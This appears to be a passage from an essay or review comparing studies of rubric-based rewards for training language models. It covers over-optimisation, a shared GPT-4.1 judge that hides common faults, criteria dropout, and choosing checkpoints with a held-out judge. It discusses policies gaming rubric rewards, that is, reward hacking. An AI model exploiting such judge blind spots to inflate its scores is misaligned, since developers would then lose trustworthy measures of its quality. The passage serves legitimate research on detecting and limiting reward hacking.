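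The claim in *Chasing the Tail* is also narrower than it sounds, because the longer runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics. In the shorter health runs, the unrefined rubric won 21.7 percent of comparisons, less than both a learned reward model trained on the policy's own answers (26.8 percent) and training the policy to imitate answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro (25.8 percent). Using a rubric doesn't seem to be enough on its own to protect against over-optimisation.

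The choice of judges made problems harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that disagreement between two models would not affect the comparison. As a result, the test couldn't reveal faults that GPT-4.1 misses in both roles. Their other measure for health, HealthBench, also grades by rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, had a panel of other models judge whole answers without a rubric.

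The baselines differed as well. Qwen3-8B-Base won only 10.8 percent of its health comparisons before training, so it could improve considerably even if it also gamed the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a model that already followed instructions well and asked whether its answers had improved. Refinement might not have changed their result much, since it can add to the imbalance towards presence-based criteria. In the clot example, two of the three new criteria rewarded more content, and the third penalized a wrong main diagnosis.

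If these remedies mostly delay the decline, it still matters when training stops. Klare advised scoring a text only after writing it. A rough equivalent here is to keep one judge out of the reward and use it only to choose among saved versions of the policy. In the dropout experiments, the best version of the 8B policy trained without dropout scored 31.2 percent in medicine and 67.5 percent in science, above the late averages with half the criteria dropped. The best versions with dropout scored 31.5 and 69.8 percent. A developer who could run the reference judge every 20 steps would therefore gain little from dropout. Choosing among 30 saved versions also leaves far less room for exploiting that judge than training on its scores for 600 steps.
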